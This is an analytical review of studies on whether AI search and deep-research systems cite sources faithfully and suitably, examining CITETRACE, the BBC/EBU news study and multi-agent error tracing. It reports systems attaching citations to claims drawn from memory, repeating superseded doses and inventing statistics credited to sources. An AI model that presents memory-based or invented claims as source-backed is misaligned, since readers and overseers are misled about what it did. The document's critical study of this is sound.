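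But most readers don't check citations. In a study by Ding and colleagues, participants looked at citations for fewer than 10% of the cited answers they received. The researchers suggest that a citation works as social proof, a sign that someone else stands behind the answer. A reader who sees it this way takes the citation to mean that the system consulted the source and is reporting what it found. If the system worked from memory, the citation misleads that reader even when the source supports the answer.

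Even when such a citation supports the statement, the reader can miss evidence against it. In the earlier example, two trials disagree on whether a vitamin prevents colds. A model that learned in training that the vitamin works may look only for a passage that agrees, and cite the favourable trial. Checking that citation would only reassure the reader, because it is correct. A model that formed its answer from both trials would be more likely to mention the disagreement.

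Faithfulness also matters to anyone who controls a system through its documents. Suppose a hospital gives a model its own guidelines and then lowers a recommended dose. A model that has memorized the old dose may keep giving it and cite the new guideline. The citation was correct before the change but would now be wrong and dangerous. Abbas and colleagues tested two models with small changes like this one, and the models repeated the old number in 4.6% and 8.5% of cases.

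Those are small open models from 2024, and current ones may do better or worse. Abbas and colleagues didn't test the leading closed models because their detection methods need token probabilities that the companies don't release. The basic test needs only the system's answers, so a hospital could run it on any system by changing some numbers in its documents and asking the same questions again.

Larger models may sometimes be more open about conflicts between a source and their memory. In about a quarter of its answers, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the altered number and the one from memory, and wrote that the source looked wrong. For a hospital, this is more useful than silently following either the document or memory, because it shows staff what needs checking.

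For a published fact-check, correctness matters more than faithfulness, provided that someone has made sure the explanation doesn't leave out conflicting evidence. When people rely on a model to answer from a particular set of documents, they need faithfulness as well.

Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should leave out the citation or list "model memory" as its source. Leaving out the citation would be honest, but readers would lose a page they could use to check the statement. It would be better to keep the supporting source and separately disclose that the answer came from memory. Developers would still have to test whether the disclosure is accurate, since a model that attaches citations by matching names could also attach the words "model memory" regardless of how it produced the answer.

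## Whether the cited source suits the question

Someone asks why they should avoid exercising after giving blood. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, answers that they are more likely to feel dizzy, tired or faint, and risk bleeding, bruising and soreness. It cites a page that contains the same statement in almost the same words, so the citation is accurate and the model very probably used the page. But the page is a blog post from the maker of a fitness app. *Verified Misguidance* reports this example and gives the citation the highest score for accuracy but the lowest for source suitability, meaning whether this kind of source should be believed on the question asked.

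The blog may well be right, but the reader would have more reason to believe the same sentence if a blood donation service had published it.

### Transparency, utility or neither

Rashkin and colleagues kept the suitability of a source separate from whether it supports the claim, because a single score would hide which of the two was the problem. Suitability could also be counted as part of transparency, since choosing good sources is arguably part of citing them properly, and few editors would accept a fitness blog as the source for medical advice. But citing the blog is still transparent in the ordinary sense, because a reader who opens it can see who published the advice and discount it.

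There is also a case for counting a source's suitability as part of utility, because an unreliable source gives little help to a reader who wants to know whether a claim is true. But readers' ratings are unlikely to reflect this when so few readers open the sources. Even a test of readers' judgement would miss the problem if the source happened to be right, because readers would come away believing something true.

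It makes more sense to score a source's suitability separately, because suitability depends on who published the source and what the question was, and neither the explanation nor the cited passage necessarily contains that information. The issue did not arise in Xing and colleagues' experiment, because a professional fact-checker had already chosen the sources.

### How CITETRACE scores a citation

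*Verified Misguidance*, published in May 2026, introduces CITETRACE, a data set built from 11,200 questions. The researchers took 400 questions from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They chose subjects that require expertise and involve commercial interests, such as medicine, law and home improvement. In March and April 2026, they put the questions to ten models with search, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The prompt set no rules for citing.

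The models produced 112,000 answers with about 1.27 million citations. After downloading the pages they could reach and removing unusable text such as code, the researchers had 761,495 citations to score. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, made all the judgements behind three scores from 1 to 5:

- Support, which the paper calls fidelity, compares the answer's text with the cited page. The score is 5 if the page supports the main claim, 4 if the answer overstates it, 3 if the page argues the opposite, 2 if the answer takes the claim out of context, and 1 if the claim isn't on the page.
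- Suitability depends on the page's subject and type of publisher. The judge picks one of ten subjects and one of six types, and a fixed table gives the score.
- Alignment compares what the user wants, such as a fact or instructions, with the purpose of the page. Another fixed table gives the score. A promotional page scores 1 for a factual question, and a tutorial scores 5 for a request for instructions.

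A score of 1 or 2 counts as a failure. These are five of the ten rows in the suitability table:

| Subject of the page | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Science | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Programming | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

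The researchers asked ten experts in each subject to rate the same combinations, and the experts' consensus rating was always within two points of the one in the table.

Overall, 30.6% of citations failed on support, 27.1% on suitability and 5.1% on alignment. The paper describes the 30.6% as citations that "distort their sources", but in four-fifths of them the judge could not find the claim on the page. A citation to a page that argues the opposite of the answer scores 3 and therefore passes. Counting those citations (1.1%) and the overstated claims (7.1%) as failures would raise the support failure rate to 38.8%.

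### Opposite profiles

The models with the most suitable sources were among the worst at reporting them:

| Model | Failed on support (%) | Failed on suitability (%) | Citations to official bodies (%) | Citations to blogs and social media (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 8.0 | 41.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9 | 14.2 | 31.2 | 13.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42.6 | 24.6 | 19.3 | 26.0 |
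| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 40.5 | 24.8 | 19.8 | 26.7 |
| Sonar | 34.1 | 30.0 | 15.8 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1 | 30.1 | 12.3 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0 | 33.5 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0 | 31.5 | 13.3 | 36.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1 | 31.7 | 11.8 | 34.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3 | 30.1 | 12.8 | 31.8 |

GPT-5 cites official bodies about three times as often as Claude Haiku and cites blogs about a sixth as often, which accounts for most of the difference in how well their sources suit the question.

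The researchers say every model faces this trade-off between support and suitability, but the pattern depends on the models from OpenAI and xAI. Among the other six, the failure rate for support ranges from 12% to 34%, while the rate for suitability stays between 30% and 33.5%. Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro, which works through a problem before answering, failed on support about half as often as the company's Sonar model, and its failure rate for suitability was only 1.5 points higher.

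#### Whether the support scores are fair

Some of the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Haiku may come from how the researchers measured support. In one example, a user asked what definition of "significant" would make it true that 99% of people infected with Covid-19 have no significant illness. GPT-5 replied that about 99.4% did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge gave this the lowest score for support, and the researchers agreed because "99.4%" did not appear on the page.

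But the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, a death rate of 0.63%, so about 99.4% survived. The page supports the figure because readers can calculate it from these estimates, just as they can calculate George Harrison's age from his date of birth. Only GPT-5's comment that this definition is too narrow goes beyond the source.

The researchers also cut every page at 50,000 characters, or roughly 8,000 words, although the judge's instructions were to read the entire source. A claim from later in a long report would therefore count as missing. This may affect GPT-5 more than other models, because almost 60% of its citations are to official bodies and research papers. The paper doesn't report how many pages exceeded the limit.

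The researchers also used different methods to extract the text to be checked, depending on the company. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the two sentences before each citation. If the earlier sentence had a different source, the judge might have looked for its claim on the wrong page.

The paper lists the data field "cited_text" as the unit it used for Anthropic. Anthropic's technical documentation, *Web search tool*, describes this field as up to 150 characters of the source, not of the answer. If the researchers checked that text, they were comparing the source with itself, and Claude's low failure rate would mean little. The sentence about giving blood is some evidence that they didn't, because it is slightly longer than 150 characters and doesn't match the page exactly. A 12% failure rate would also be hard to explain if the text came from the page. Still, the paper doesn't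 make clear where Claude's sentences came from.

### How much depends on the company

Models from the same company usually had similar scores. Differences between companies accounted for 88% of the variation among the ten models in support, and 96% in both suitability and alignment. The rest came from differences between each company's two models. The researchers suggest that this is because a company's models share a search engine, which determines the pages the models can choose from.

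These percentages leave out the variation among citations from the same model, which is much larger than the variation between the models' averages. Dividing the paper's figures for companies by the total variation across all citations gives about 7% for support, 4% for suitability and less than 1% for alignment. Knowing which company made a model is therefore little help in predicting whether a particular citation is good.

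The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the search engine, because two models from one company may have similar training and the researchers used the same method to extract text from both. The paper acknowledges that it can't separate the effects of finding sources and writing the answer.

### Whether the failures are independent

If the three failures were unrelated, the share of citations with all three would be the product of their rates:

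0.051 × 0.306 × 0.271 ≈ 0.0042, or 0.42%

The researchers found all three in 3,174 citations, which is also 0.42%, and concluded that the failures are independent. But independence also requires each pair of failures to overlap as often as chance predicts. The paper reports that 22.2% of citations failed only on support, 19.8% only on suitability and 2.2% only on alignment. With the overall rates, this is enough to work out how often each pair occurred together:

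| Failures | Expected if independent (%) | Actual (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Support and suitability | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| Support and alignment | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Suitability and alignment | 1.4 | 1.1 |

About 24% of citations to unsuitable sources failed on support, compared with 33% of citations to suitable ones. The failures are therefore not quite independent, and the exact match for all three is partly luck. Models may follow the wording of blogs more closely, or the judge may have missed more of the support in long official documents.

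The researchers' practical point still holds, because most bad citations have only one fault. Checking only whether the source supports the claim would miss the 19.8% of citations whose only fault is an unsuitable source.

### What the suitability rate depends on

The suitability table scores a source by the subject of the page, not the subject of the question. Suppose someone asks whether hibiscus tea lowers blood pressure, and a model cites a recipe blog. If the judge files the page under everyday life, the page scores 4, although a blog on medicine scores 1. The score can therefore be wrong even when the judge classifies the page correctly.

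The overall rate also depends on which scores the researchers counted as failures. Most unsuitable sources scored 2, just below a pass, and a third of all citations scored 3. The rate would fall from 27.1% to 5.6% if only a score of 1 counted as a failure, and rise to 60.4% if scores of 1 to 3 all did.

The researchers stress that sources are worse where mistakes are most dangerous. In medicine, law and finance, 38.3% of citations were unsuitable, compared with 21.1% in other subjects. But in three of the other subjects (everyday life, shopping and travel, and social and professional matters), no type of source scores below 3, so no citation there can count as unsuitable. Excluding those subjects raises the 21.1% to about 31% and removes much of the gap.

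The failure rates are also uncertain because the researchers retrieved only 58.3% of the web addresses that the models cited. They call the rates lower bounds because blogs and forums were especially likely to block the download. But a quarter of the addresses they couldn't retrieve led to PDFs or other office documents, and the missing PDFs were mostly from official bodies and research publishers. Leaving out those PDFs makes the models' sources look less suitable than they were. Leaving out forums doesn't always make the rates too low either, since forums score 5 for programming.

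The paper gives the share of users who see at least one failed citation as "up to 96%" in the abstract and "up to 90%" in the introduction. The study had no users, so both figures are shares of answers. In the appendix, the share of answers with at least one failure of any kind ranges from 71.3% for Claude Haiku to 96.1% for the reasoning version of Grok. Across all answers with citations that the researchers could score, it works out at about 88%.

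This share also rises with the number of citations. Claude Sonnet's citations failed about as often as Claude Haiku's, but Sonnet had 12.7 scored citations per answer and Haiku had 5.3. As a result, 89.5% of Sonnet's answers contained a failure. A model could improve on this measure just by citing less.

### What journalists noticed

A journalist can consider a source's reputation, age and tone, none of which are in the suitability table. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, relied on such judgements in their study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers from May and June 2025.

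The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The similarity to CITETRACE's 30.6% is a coincidence, because that figure is a share of citations rather than answers.

The journalists rated whether the source supported the claims, but they also objected to missing links and unsuitable sources, so the 31% doesn't show how often the sources were unsuitable. Gemini's rate was high in large part because 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page.

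The journalists' examples are more informative about suitability, and CITETRACE's table would miss several of them:

- ChatGPT and Copilot cited a Czech news site that the Czech army's secret service had identified as a source of Russian disinformation. The table gives every news outlet the same score within a subject, and that score is always a pass.
- Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006, and the table takes no account of a page's age.
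- Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a satirical segment from Radio France. If the judge filed this under social matters, it would pass whatever its type. The alignment score might catch it, because an opinion piece scores 1 for a factual question.

However, the broadcasters have a stake in which sources assistants cite. Several objected to answers that relied on Wikipedia, and Canada's CBC wanted assistants to cite public broadcasters and other news media directly. Every question also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The EBU and BBC suggest this may be why Gemini often credited a broadcaster without linking to its work, so the problem may be less common in ordinary use.

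The BBC had run a similar test on answers from December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers to the BBC's questions that had significant sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10% for Copilot but stayed at about 47% for Gemini. The comparison is approximate because the first round used paid versions of some assistants.

The international study seems not to have been repeated by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 results. CITETRACE has newer data on Gemini, but its failure rates exclude answers without citations, so they can't show whether Gemini now provides links more often. They also exclude links that don't work. The researchers could not reach the addresses in 14% to 16% of the Gemini models' citations, compared with 2% to 5% for the other companies' models.

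## Why models depart from their sources

A model can read and cite a suitable page and still write something the page doesn't support. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when models work as deep research agents.

### How strong models score

The researchers tested 14 models on questions from two public benchmarks. A program split each report into sentences, matched the sentences with the links they cited and tried to download the pages. The researchers then used another model to check whether each page was about the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts. The table shows eight of the models.

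| Model | Questions that produced a cited report (%) | Working links (%) | Pages on the right topic (%) | Claims supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0 | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
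| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 40.0 | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on the right topic, but the judge found support for only 39% to 77% of claims. A reader who skims a linked page will usually find the right subject, even when the page doesn't support the claim. Some newer models did worse than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

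These figures are less precise than they look, because each model probably answered about 30 questions. The paper reports 130 questions, but every percentage in the first column is a whole number of thirtieths (83.3% is 25 out of 30), and 130 questions could not produce 83.3% or 93.3%.

The judge may also have been too strict. It counted a claim as unsupported if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand while adjusting it, but they report no rate of agreement. It is also harder to judge whether a page supports a claim than whether it is on topic. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, the best of eight judges had an F1 of 0.91 for topic and 0.75 for support.

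The judge of topic saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. The judge of support may have had the same limit. The paper doesn't mention one, but its outline of the program gives both judges the same page text. If the limit applied to both, any claim drawn from further down a page would count as unsupported, and the scores in the last column would be too low.

The audit predates Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and the evidence on recent models covers narrower tasks. In *Verifiable by Construction*, models had to support clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash attached a quotation that matched the source to between 98% and 100% of their claims, while GPT-4.1 mini did so for only 34%. A quotation that matches the source may still fail to support the claim.

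*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) reports a less favourable result for six systems, including OpenAI's Astra. The systems received a research question with a set of papers and described how close the papers came to it. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a paper was a near match. The exact rate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 38% to 100%, but the systems were misdescribing papers they had been given.

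### Why another benchmark gives higher scores

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), one of the two benchmarks that supplied Onweller and colleagues' questions, has its own citation score, and its results are much higher. It tested four commercial deep research agents in April and May 2025, and the cited pages supported between 78% (OpenAI) and 90% (Perplexity) of their statements. For twelve ordinary models with search, the range was 39% to 94%.

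Part of the gap probably comes from how the two methods pair sentences with citations. Onweller and colleagues' program applies a citation to the sentence that carries it and to any uncited sentences before it. In the five-sentence explanation about the anglerfish, the citations follow sentences 2 and 4, so the program would check sentence 1, "the claim is false", against passage 8 and sentence 3 against passage 10. Du and colleagues instead have a model extract each statement together with the link it cites, which would probably yield only sentences 2 and 4. If a judge accepted those two sentences and rejected sentences 1 and 3, the paragraph would score 100% by Du and colleagues' method and 50% by Onweller and colleagues'.

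The studies also differed in how much the models searched. Du and colleagues limited ordinary models to five rounds of search where the settings allowed it, while Onweller and colleagues told their agents to search to a minimum depth. When Onweller and colleagues allowed only two tool calls (requests to search the web or open a page), both models they tried scored about 80%, close to the results on DeepResearch Bench.

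Errors by Du and colleagues' judge are a less likely explanation for the gap. On 100 pairs of statement and page, the judge agreed with people on 96% of the supported statements and 92% of the unsupported ones. At those rates, a system with a true score of 80% would get about 78%. Their averaging doesn't explain the gap either, because a report without citations counts as 0 and lowers the score.

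The two methods also treat every failure alike. A judge that answers only yes or no can't distinguish a sentence with one missing detail from one that the page contradicts. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs its judge to distinguish full support, partial support, contradiction and insufficient material, and not to count a page that failed to load as a contradiction. The judge must also decide separately whether the original citation supports a claim and whether any available evidence does. Scores in this form would be easier to compare between studies.

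For now, it's safest to compare systems only within one study. In Du and colleagues' results, Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro scored 39% and its Sonar model 74%, but in the CITETRACE data from 2026, Sonar Reasoning Pro failed on support about half as often as Sonar. The products may have changed in between. Judges also change. In May 2026 the maintainers of *DeepResearch Bench* switched to GPT-5.4 mini for checking citations, and they list results from the old and new evaluators on separate leaderboards. On another benchmark, DRACO, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality, according to Rao and colleagues.

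These scores do not show why models make unsupported claims. Possible causes include choosing citations by matching words, training that rewards only right answers, and poor evidence selection. Researchers have proposed several others, with support ranging from controlled experiments to guesswork.

### What the model remembers

In the first version of their paper, Xing and colleagues examined the explanations with the lowest attribution F1 and found invented statements in 60% of them. They think the models "likely" produced these from parametric knowledge instead of the evidence passages.

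This is weak evidence that memory causes bad citations. Xing and colleagues don't report how many explanations they examined, or how often the better ones contained invented statements. If 60% of the better ones did too, the inventions would not explain the low scores. Where the invented statements came from is also a guess. A model might have remembered a false detail from training, but it might equally have made one up by combining words from two passages.

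The experiments by Abbas and colleagues are more convincing. The researchers changed a number in the passages, and some models still repeated the original from memory, which means memory can override a source. But the experiments covered only single numbers and small open models, so they don't show how much of a strong model's unsupported text comes from memory.

A model can also add facts from memory that its sources leave out. The two passages about the museum's anglerfish don't give the length of a typical one, so a model that added it would contradict neither passage. Altering the passages can't reveal this kind of addition, because they contain no length to alter.

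### How much the model reads

In a separate test, Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls while using the same model. The table gives the share of claims that the judge found supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
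| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper gives the average fall as "approximately 42%", meaning percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its starting score and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 28%. At every depth, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on the right topic, so the models were still finding relevant pages.

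The samples seem small. The paper doesn't give the number of citations at each depth, but the percentages fit low counts, such as 11 of 14 for GPT-5.4 at 2 calls, 20 of 120 for GPT-5.4 at 150 calls, and 29 of 39 for Claude at 10 calls. In the main test, the researchers checked 2,159 links from GPT-5.4, or about 70 per report if there were 30 reports. At that rate, 120 citations could come from two reports.

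If these counts are right, chance alone is unlikely to explain all of GPT-5.4's fall, though one or two difficult topics could have exaggerated it. Claude's decline from 74% at 10 calls to 58% at 150 could be due to chance. Another reason for caution is the main test, in which the major companies' models made between 73 and 211 tool calls. If those figures are per report, GPT-5.4 should have scored between 17% and 37% based on the depth test, but it scored 48%.

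#### Whether too much material is the reason

Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, suggesting that a model given more pages is more likely to mix up facts from different ones. They also point out that OpenAI's models produced the most citations but had less support than Anthropic's best models. Du and colleagues' results don't show such a trade-off. Google's agent averaged 111 supported statements per report and was slightly more accurate than OpenAI's, which averaged 41.

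The depth test doesn't show that overload is the reason, because other things change when a model searches more. Its report may get longer, with more uncited sentences before each citation, and the program would then look for all of those sentences on the cited page. The model may also attempt harder claims, such as comparisons between several studies. A better test of overload would let the model search 150 times but give it only a few of the pages when it writes.

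Giving a model more of each source can help. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, kept the sources the same and changed how much of each one the model was given. The 4-billion-parameter model ran on a laptop and wrote cited reports on 63 research questions. An entailment model then checked each claim against its source.

| Characters shown per source | Claims supported, right papers supplied (%) | Claims supported, papers found by search (%) |
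|---|---|---|
| 400 | 37 | 45 |
| 800 | 51 | 55 |
| 1,200 | 52 | 57 |
| 1,500 | 58 | 58 |

Support rose in both conditions, and a second scorer confirmed the rise. At 1,500 characters, support was no different whether the model had the papers experts cited or the ones its own search found. The model could report a less relevant paper as accurately as a relevant one, so better searching would improve which papers it cites but not necessarily how well it reports them.

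This controlled experiment shows that giving a model too little of a source can cause unsupported claims. This is probably because a model given only the first lines of a paper fills in the rest, though Chaganti didn't test this. Adding more text may stop helping at some length. Even 1,500 characters is only about 250 words, and Chaganti cites an earlier study in which replacing selected extracts with full pages lowered citation scores.

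### What an explanation adds

Besides the facts that answer a question, an explanation needs definitions, background, examples and sentences that connect one fact to the next, and the sources may not contain them. For example, the third sentence about the anglerfish connects facts by inferring that the fish in the exhibit is not of typical size.

Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026), in *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, studied this problem in programming lessons. They took 90 popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and three open textbooks on Java, Python and Pharo. Six models, the newest of which were GPT-4o and Llama 3, answered the questions using extracts that a search program found in the textbook. The models were prompted to combine the extracts and cite a page for every statement.

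The researchers then split each explanation into clauses and compared them with the clauses in the textbook. A clause counted as adhering if its numerical representation was at least 70% similar to that of a clause in the textbook. The median share of adhering clauses ranged from 22% for GPT-4o to 40% for GPT-3.5. Without the extracts, the median was 0%, even though the models answered the questions correctly.

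Many of the additions were examples. When asked how to read a file with a specific encoding in Pharo, GPT-4o recommended a component called UTF8TextConverter, which the textbook never mentions. The name presumably came from the model's training data. The model may draw on that data when an explanation needs an example and the extracts don't include one.

These percentages can't be compared with the shares of supported claims in the other studies, because they measure similarity of meaning and wording. A clause that follows from the textbook but isn't stated there may fail, although it would pass the "according to" test. It's also possible that a clause would pass if it reversed the textbook's meaning in nearly the same words. The percentages also depend heavily on the cut-off, and almost nothing would count at 90% similarity.

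#### Finding evidence for unasked questions

Sovrano and Bacchelli's remedy builds on the philosopher Peter Achinstein's theory that people who explain something also answer questions that the listener hasn't asked. Someone who asks "What is dependency injection?" may first need to know what a dependency is. An ordinary system searches only for the question as asked, so the model has no evidence for the rest. Their method, chain-of-illocution prompting, searches for both:

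1. Before anyone asks anything, a model goes through the textbook and writes questions that each paragraph answers. This produced 40,737 questions for the Java textbook.
2. When a user asks something, the system retrieves 25 related questions from this collection and adds simple ones of the form "What is X?" about terms in the user's question.
3. It searches the textbook for passages that answer each question, discards questions without any, and keeps the five with the closest matches.
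4. The model receives the original question, the five extra questions and all their passages, and writes the explanation.

Across the six models, adherence rose by an average of 34% relative to the ordinary system. Llama 3 8B improved most, from a median of 33% to 55%. The gain for GPT-4o was not statistically significant, and the results for Mixtral were weak. (The paper gives GPT-4o's gain as 8.1%, but also reports a median of 0.33 with the new method, which would be a gain of 50%, so the exact figure is unclear.)

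The improvement is experimental evidence that models depart from a source partly because they lack passages for the supporting parts of an explanation. But the new method also gives the model more of the textbook to read, and the experiment didn't compare it with a system that retrieved the same amount of extra text for the original question alone. Sovrano and Bacchelli mention that changing the number of extracts made little difference to the ordinary system, so the amount of text is less likely to explain the result.

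Most clauses still failed the test for four of the six models, so missing passages can't be the only cause. From reading GPT-4o's outputs, the researchers think it ignores extracts that don't fit its prior assumptions about what is useful for the answer, but they did not test this.

In ratings by 165 people, the new method's closer adherence to sources did not significantly lower satisfaction, relevance or perceived correctness compared with the ordinary system. But close adherence can lead to errors when the search misses something. The Pharo textbook rarely mentions an operator called "yourself", and the search program failed to find it. Smaller models, which kept more closely to the extracts, wrongly answered that the operator didn't exist, while larger models usually answered correctly from memory.

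### Where errors enter a multi-step system

Many research systems split the work among several agents, each a language model with its own task. One agent searches and summarises, another turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator directs the others and assembles the final report. A fact or its citation can get lost whenever one agent passes text to the next.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, located these losses in three open-source systems. For a given sentence, they compared an agent's output only with what that agent had received. An agent was therefore not at fault for repeating someone else's mistake. They distinguished four kinds of mistake:

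- **Hallucination:** nothing the agent received fully supports the sentence.
- **Reliance on uncited input:** the sentence is supported, but only by material that arrived without a citation.
- **Uncited output:** the agent had cited material but dropped the citation.
- **Insufficient citations:** the sentence has a citation, but not all the ones it needs.

The second sentence about the anglerfish, with its borrowed word "oversized", would be a case of insufficient citations.

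The researchers sampled up to 200 sentences or extracts per agent, from work on 20 questions. The table gives the percentage with a mistake.

| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting from one document | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Summarising one document | – | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Summarising all documents from a search | 62.0 | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
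| Writing chapters | – | 61.6 | – |
| Assembling the report (orchestrator) | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Agents that handled one document at a time made by far the fewest mistakes. This fits a result mentioned in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), in which GPT-4 Turbo answered eight questions about journal articles with 86% to 98% accuracy. Combining documents seems harder than reporting on them one at a time. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the agents in each system also differ in their instructions and often in the model they use.

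#### Tracing errors back from the report

Mistakes in an agent's notes matter only if they reach the reader, so Hirsch and colleagues also traced unsupported sentences in the final reports back to their origin. If the orchestrator's inputs did not support its sentence, they attributed the error to the orchestrator. Otherwise, they repeated the check on the agent that had supplied the text.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, although it made fewer mistakes per sentence than the agent that wrote its notes. The figure was 52.6% for MS-Agent and 100% for TrajectoryKit. The tracing procedure may exaggerate the orchestrator's share because it stops at the first failure it finds. If the notes contained an invented fact and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the procedure would attribute the error only to the orchestrator.

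About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations. Most of the others were missing or incomplete citations, where the system had a source but readers couldn't use the citation to check the sentence. TrajectoryKit's errors were more serious, because 95% of them were hallucinations and its orchestrator often attached invented statistics to sources that didn't contain them.

Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the strength of the underlying model determines which kind of mistake dominates. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model for every task, while the other two systems use stronger models for the orchestrator than for the agents below it. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that this is only an observation. Testing it would require running the same system with the same model in every role.

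The tracing method is reasonably reliable but not exact. On 50 sentences from AI-Q that people had also classified, its category matched theirs 76% of the time.

#### Two changes to the system

Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one, they gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the notes. In the other, they added one sentence instructing it not to use information without a citation.

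| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 |
| Extracts in place of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 |

Both changes raised citation recall by about 5 points without lowering the quality of the reports. The gains are similar in size to the standard errors in the table, so they could be due to chance. But all versions answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question might show the gains more clearly.

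The results are consistent with the diagnosis that citations get lost in the notes and in the orchestrator's writing. After the added instruction, the orchestrator's share of errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%. But about 30% of sentences lacked full support in both versions.

### Drafts that nobody checks

A model normally writes an explanation from beginning to end and returns it without comparing it with the sources. If the model could detect its own mistakes, checking the draft should remove many of them.

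Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, tried this with GPT-3.5 and claims from PolitiHop. In their method, two copies of the model act as debaters and look for mistakes in a draft. One has a list of common error types and the other doesn't. Each reads the other's criticisms and revises its own until a third copy decides that they agree, or until they reach a fixed number of rounds. A fourth copy then rewrites the draft using both sets of criticisms. People looked for errors in 20 explanations from each method:

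| Method | Explanations without errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4 | 25 |
| Writing out reasoning first | 1 | 42 |
| One model revising its own draft | 4 | 32 |
| Debate | 6 | 17 |

Debate reduced errors by about a third, but it produced only two more error-free explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When one model revised its own draft, errors increased. Kim and colleagues blame vague feedback that led the model to make the wrong changes.

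They also write that 80% of the ordinary explanations contained "hallucinated details", but this overstates the result because they count irrelevant evidence as an error. One of their examples comes from a fact-check of a political list that the comedian Jeff Foxworthy supposedly wrote. An explanation that mentions his famous "redneck" jokes is counted as containing an error, even though the source mentions them too.

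Automatic scores would have missed most of these problems. GPT-4 Turbo gave all four methods average ratings between 4.7 and 5 out of 5 for agreement with the evidence. Its ratings barely correlated with people's judgements (Kendall's tau was at most 0.15), so they are a poor guide for revision.

In a separate experiment with short reports, Chaganti tested newer ways of revising. A verifier outside the model identified weakly supported claims, and the system then deleted them, rewrote them or attached different citations. All three repairs made the reports more cautious and increased the share of supported claims by a similar amount, but the revised reports also cited fewer of the papers that experts had considered relevant. The share of supported claims multiplied by the share of relevant papers cited was about 0.19 with or without repairs.

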